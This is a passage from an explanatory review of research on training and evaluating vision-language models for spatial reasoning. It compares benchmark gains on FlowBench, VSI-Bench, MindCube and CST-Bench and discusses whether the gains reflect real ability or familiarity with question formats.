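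The detected list also helped on benchmarks that Kocour and colleagues had not used while building their software. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 8.1 points on MMSI-Bench, which has questions about sets of images, and 5.2 on the multi-view part of SPBench. Familiarity with the questions can't explain these gains, since nobody trained the model on any of them. However, the list gives the model some information it would otherwise have to infer. The largest gain on VSI-Bench, 21.0 points, was on room size, and the list includes the floor area. The score on object size fell by 7.4 points because the boxes often covered only part of a large object.

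Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 17.7 of the 26.2 points it had gained from the perfect list when the list was deliberately altered to omit an object the question was about, but only 1.7 when unrelated objects were added. The model also tended to rely on the list more than the video. Some errors should have pushed the answer in a known direction, such as doubling the size of a box for a question about size. The answer moved that way 66.4% of the time, compared with 21.5% without a list.

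### Practice with imagined moves

Training may help a model supply the missing step itself. *FlowBench* provides about 420,000 training questions about moving an object in a simulated home. It also has two test sets, one with 714 questions about simulated rooms from a different source and one with 1,083 questions about real images of robot arms at tables. Each real question also has a picture taken after the move, so *FlowBench* can compare how well a model imagines the outcome with how well it reads the outcome from the picture. It makes the same comparison in simulation.

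| Qwen3-VL-8B | Simulated, imagined | Simulated, shown | Real, imagined | Real, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.9% | 50.4% | 42.7% | 55.7% |
| After training on simulated homes | 76.3% | 73.9% | 59.6% | 73.6% |

Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16.9 points on real images when it had to imagine the outcome, which is impressive because its training included no real images. Two other models gained at least as much. But Qwen3-VL-8B also gained 17.9 points when it could see the outcome, so the gap between imagining and seeing grew from 13.0 points to 14.0. The training seems to have taught the model to answer spatial questions about pictures in general, and there is no sign that it improved the model's ability to imagine outcomes in real scenes.

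Some of this general improvement may come from learning the question format. In one type of question, the model must pick the three objects that would be closest to the moved one. On real images, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 7.9%, which is about chance, to 58.0%. The model may have started so low because it didn't understand the question.

Only one kind of question in the real test, whether the moved object would be nearer the camera than another, has no counterpart in the simulated training. On these questions, Qwen3-VL-8B went from 62.1% to 62.8% and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B from 58.9% to 61.4%. Qwen3.5-9B gained more, from 50.0% to 62.6%, though a score of exactly 50% suggests it had been giving the same answer every time. If the training had mainly improved how models imagine moves, scores on these questions should have risen along with the rest. Most of the gain came on the kinds of question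 that also appear in the training, although the designers cite the large differences between the simulated and real sets as evidence of a real gain in ability.

The strongest commercial models did far better without this training. On the real images, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.9% with maximum reasoning, while people scored 77.2%. Seeing the outcome added only 3.1 and 1.4 points to the models' scores, so they have largely overcome the difficulty older models had with imagining simple moves on a tabletop. They may have seen some of the robot videos in training, since those are public. In the simulated rooms, where distances are harder to judge, GPT-6 Astra scored 60.2% and people scored 64.2%. Seeing the outcome did not help the commercial models there, so their difficulty was in perceiving the room.

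The designers also had a model draw the outcome before answering. PSI-0.6, which can generate images, scored 55.7% when it answered directly and 50.7% when it answered from its own picture of the moved object. In one example, the generated picture was missing the marker for an object mentioned in the question.

### Training on the steps as well as the answers

Comparing two trained copies of a model is a better way to rule out familiarity with the format. Wang and Gao trained both copies on the same questions about colored shapes and added a penalty to one of them:

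E = ½ Σ<sub>i,j</sub> W<sub>ij</sub> ‖h<sub>i</sub> − h<sub>j</sub>‖²

Here h<sub>i</sub> is the model's internal representation of object i, without the part that depends on color and shape. The weight W<sub>ij</sub> is close to 1 when objects i and j are near each other and close to 0 when they are far apart. The penalty is high when the model represents two neighbors very differently, so training pushes the model towards an internal map that resembles the room.

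After 500 training steps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.6% on VSI-Bench with the penalty and 29.3% without it. On MindCube, which tests whether models can combine a few views of a scene, it scored 48.3% with the penalty and 41.3% without it. Both benchmarks show scenes very unlike the colored shapes, and both copies of the model were trained on the same questions, so this is good evidence that the penalty improved something other than test-taking. The size of the gain is less certain. Wang and Gao report results for the penalty strength that did best on VSI-Bench, and a penalty three times as strong lowered the score to 28.6%. Their main comparison also leaves out the untrained model, so the penalty might have offset harm done by ordinary training.

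Zhang and Lu's remedy is to train a model to write out the state of the scene before and after each change. They tested Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of claims, one true and one false, about scenes it had not trained on. For scenes with a described change, the model judged both claims correctly in 31.6% of pairs before this training. Training on answers alone raised this to 38.7%, and adding the intermediate states raised it to 68.4%. The extra 30 points can't come from practice with the answer format, because both trained versions had that practice. But the test questions come from the same process as the training questions, so the model may have learned to handle little beyond these particular changes.

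Li and colleagues use a related idea in CST-Bench, also from November 2026. Its 7,082 questions are about photographs of everyday scenes, and each comes with notes on the original arrangement, the effect of the change, and what should stay the same. They train one copy of a model, the teacher, to write out these three points. A second copy, the student, sees only the picture and the question. As the student writes its own answer, training shifts its probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. This is called self-distillation because both copies start as the same model.

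| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | CST-Bench | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench | BLINK, two spatial tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 46.0% | 65.0% | 73.5% |
| Answers only | 50.3% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 68.5% |
| Self-distillation without the notes | 53.3% | 51.8% | 76.1% | 74.9% |
| Self-distillation with the notes | 55.2% | 49.5% | 76.9% | 76.6% |

Practice with the answers alone, without the notes, accounts for most of the rise from 17.0% to 55.2%. That practice lowered the scores on two of the three outside benchmarks, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned how CST-Bench works. Self-distillation transferred better, but the notes added only 1.9 points on CST-Bench, or nine of the 480 test questions, and lowered the score on 3DSRBench.

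A model could also answer many of the questions with a simple trick. In most of the benchmark's twelve kinds of change, the correct answer is either the opposite of what the picture shows or a relation that the wording of the change suggests. For example, a mirror image turns left into right, moving an object across another reverses their order, and a view from the opposite side swaps front and behind. Li and colleagues' diagnostic scores support the suspicion that the model uses this trick. After the full training, it scored 1.5% on identifying the effect of a change and 0.6% on identifying what stays the same. A model that worked through the change as the teacher does should have done much better on both.

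### Beyond geometry

None of these five remedies has been tested on inferring what people did in a room or whether a device is working. For activity, the closest attempt is still Gu and colleagues' training on intent, and they measured its gain on questions from the same source.

The closest test for hidden things is FlowBench's questions about whether an object would be out of sight after a move, where guessing would score 50%. In simulation, training raised the scores of all three open-weight models on these questions by at least 17 points. On real images, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 50.7% to 62.2%, but Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 37.2% to 31.9% and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B from 47.9% to 36.1%. Scores that far below guessing suggest that these two models relied on a cue that tends to indicate the wrong answer in real images.

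After Zhang and Lu's training, the model answered "Unknown" less often on claims that can't be settled from the picture. On questions that combine several views or moments, it judged 96.1% of the true and false pairs correctly, up from 39.9%, but its accuracy on all claims fell from 48.6% to 45.3%. Failing to answer "Unknown" would be a worse problem for hidden states than for geometry. A model trained this way might say that a laptop is charging when the photograph shows only a cable disappearing behind the desk.

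Kocour and colleagues' list of 3D boxes gives each object's center and size but not its orientation or state, so it would place the laptop and the mug correctly but leave out the charging light. The cable's box would overlap the mug's whether the cable ran in front of the mug or behind it, so the list wouldn't show which. The list would also leave out the socket behind the desk, because the software lists only what it detects in the frames. Models tend to rely on the list over the video, so a model that could have predicted where the socket is might instead answer that there isn't one.
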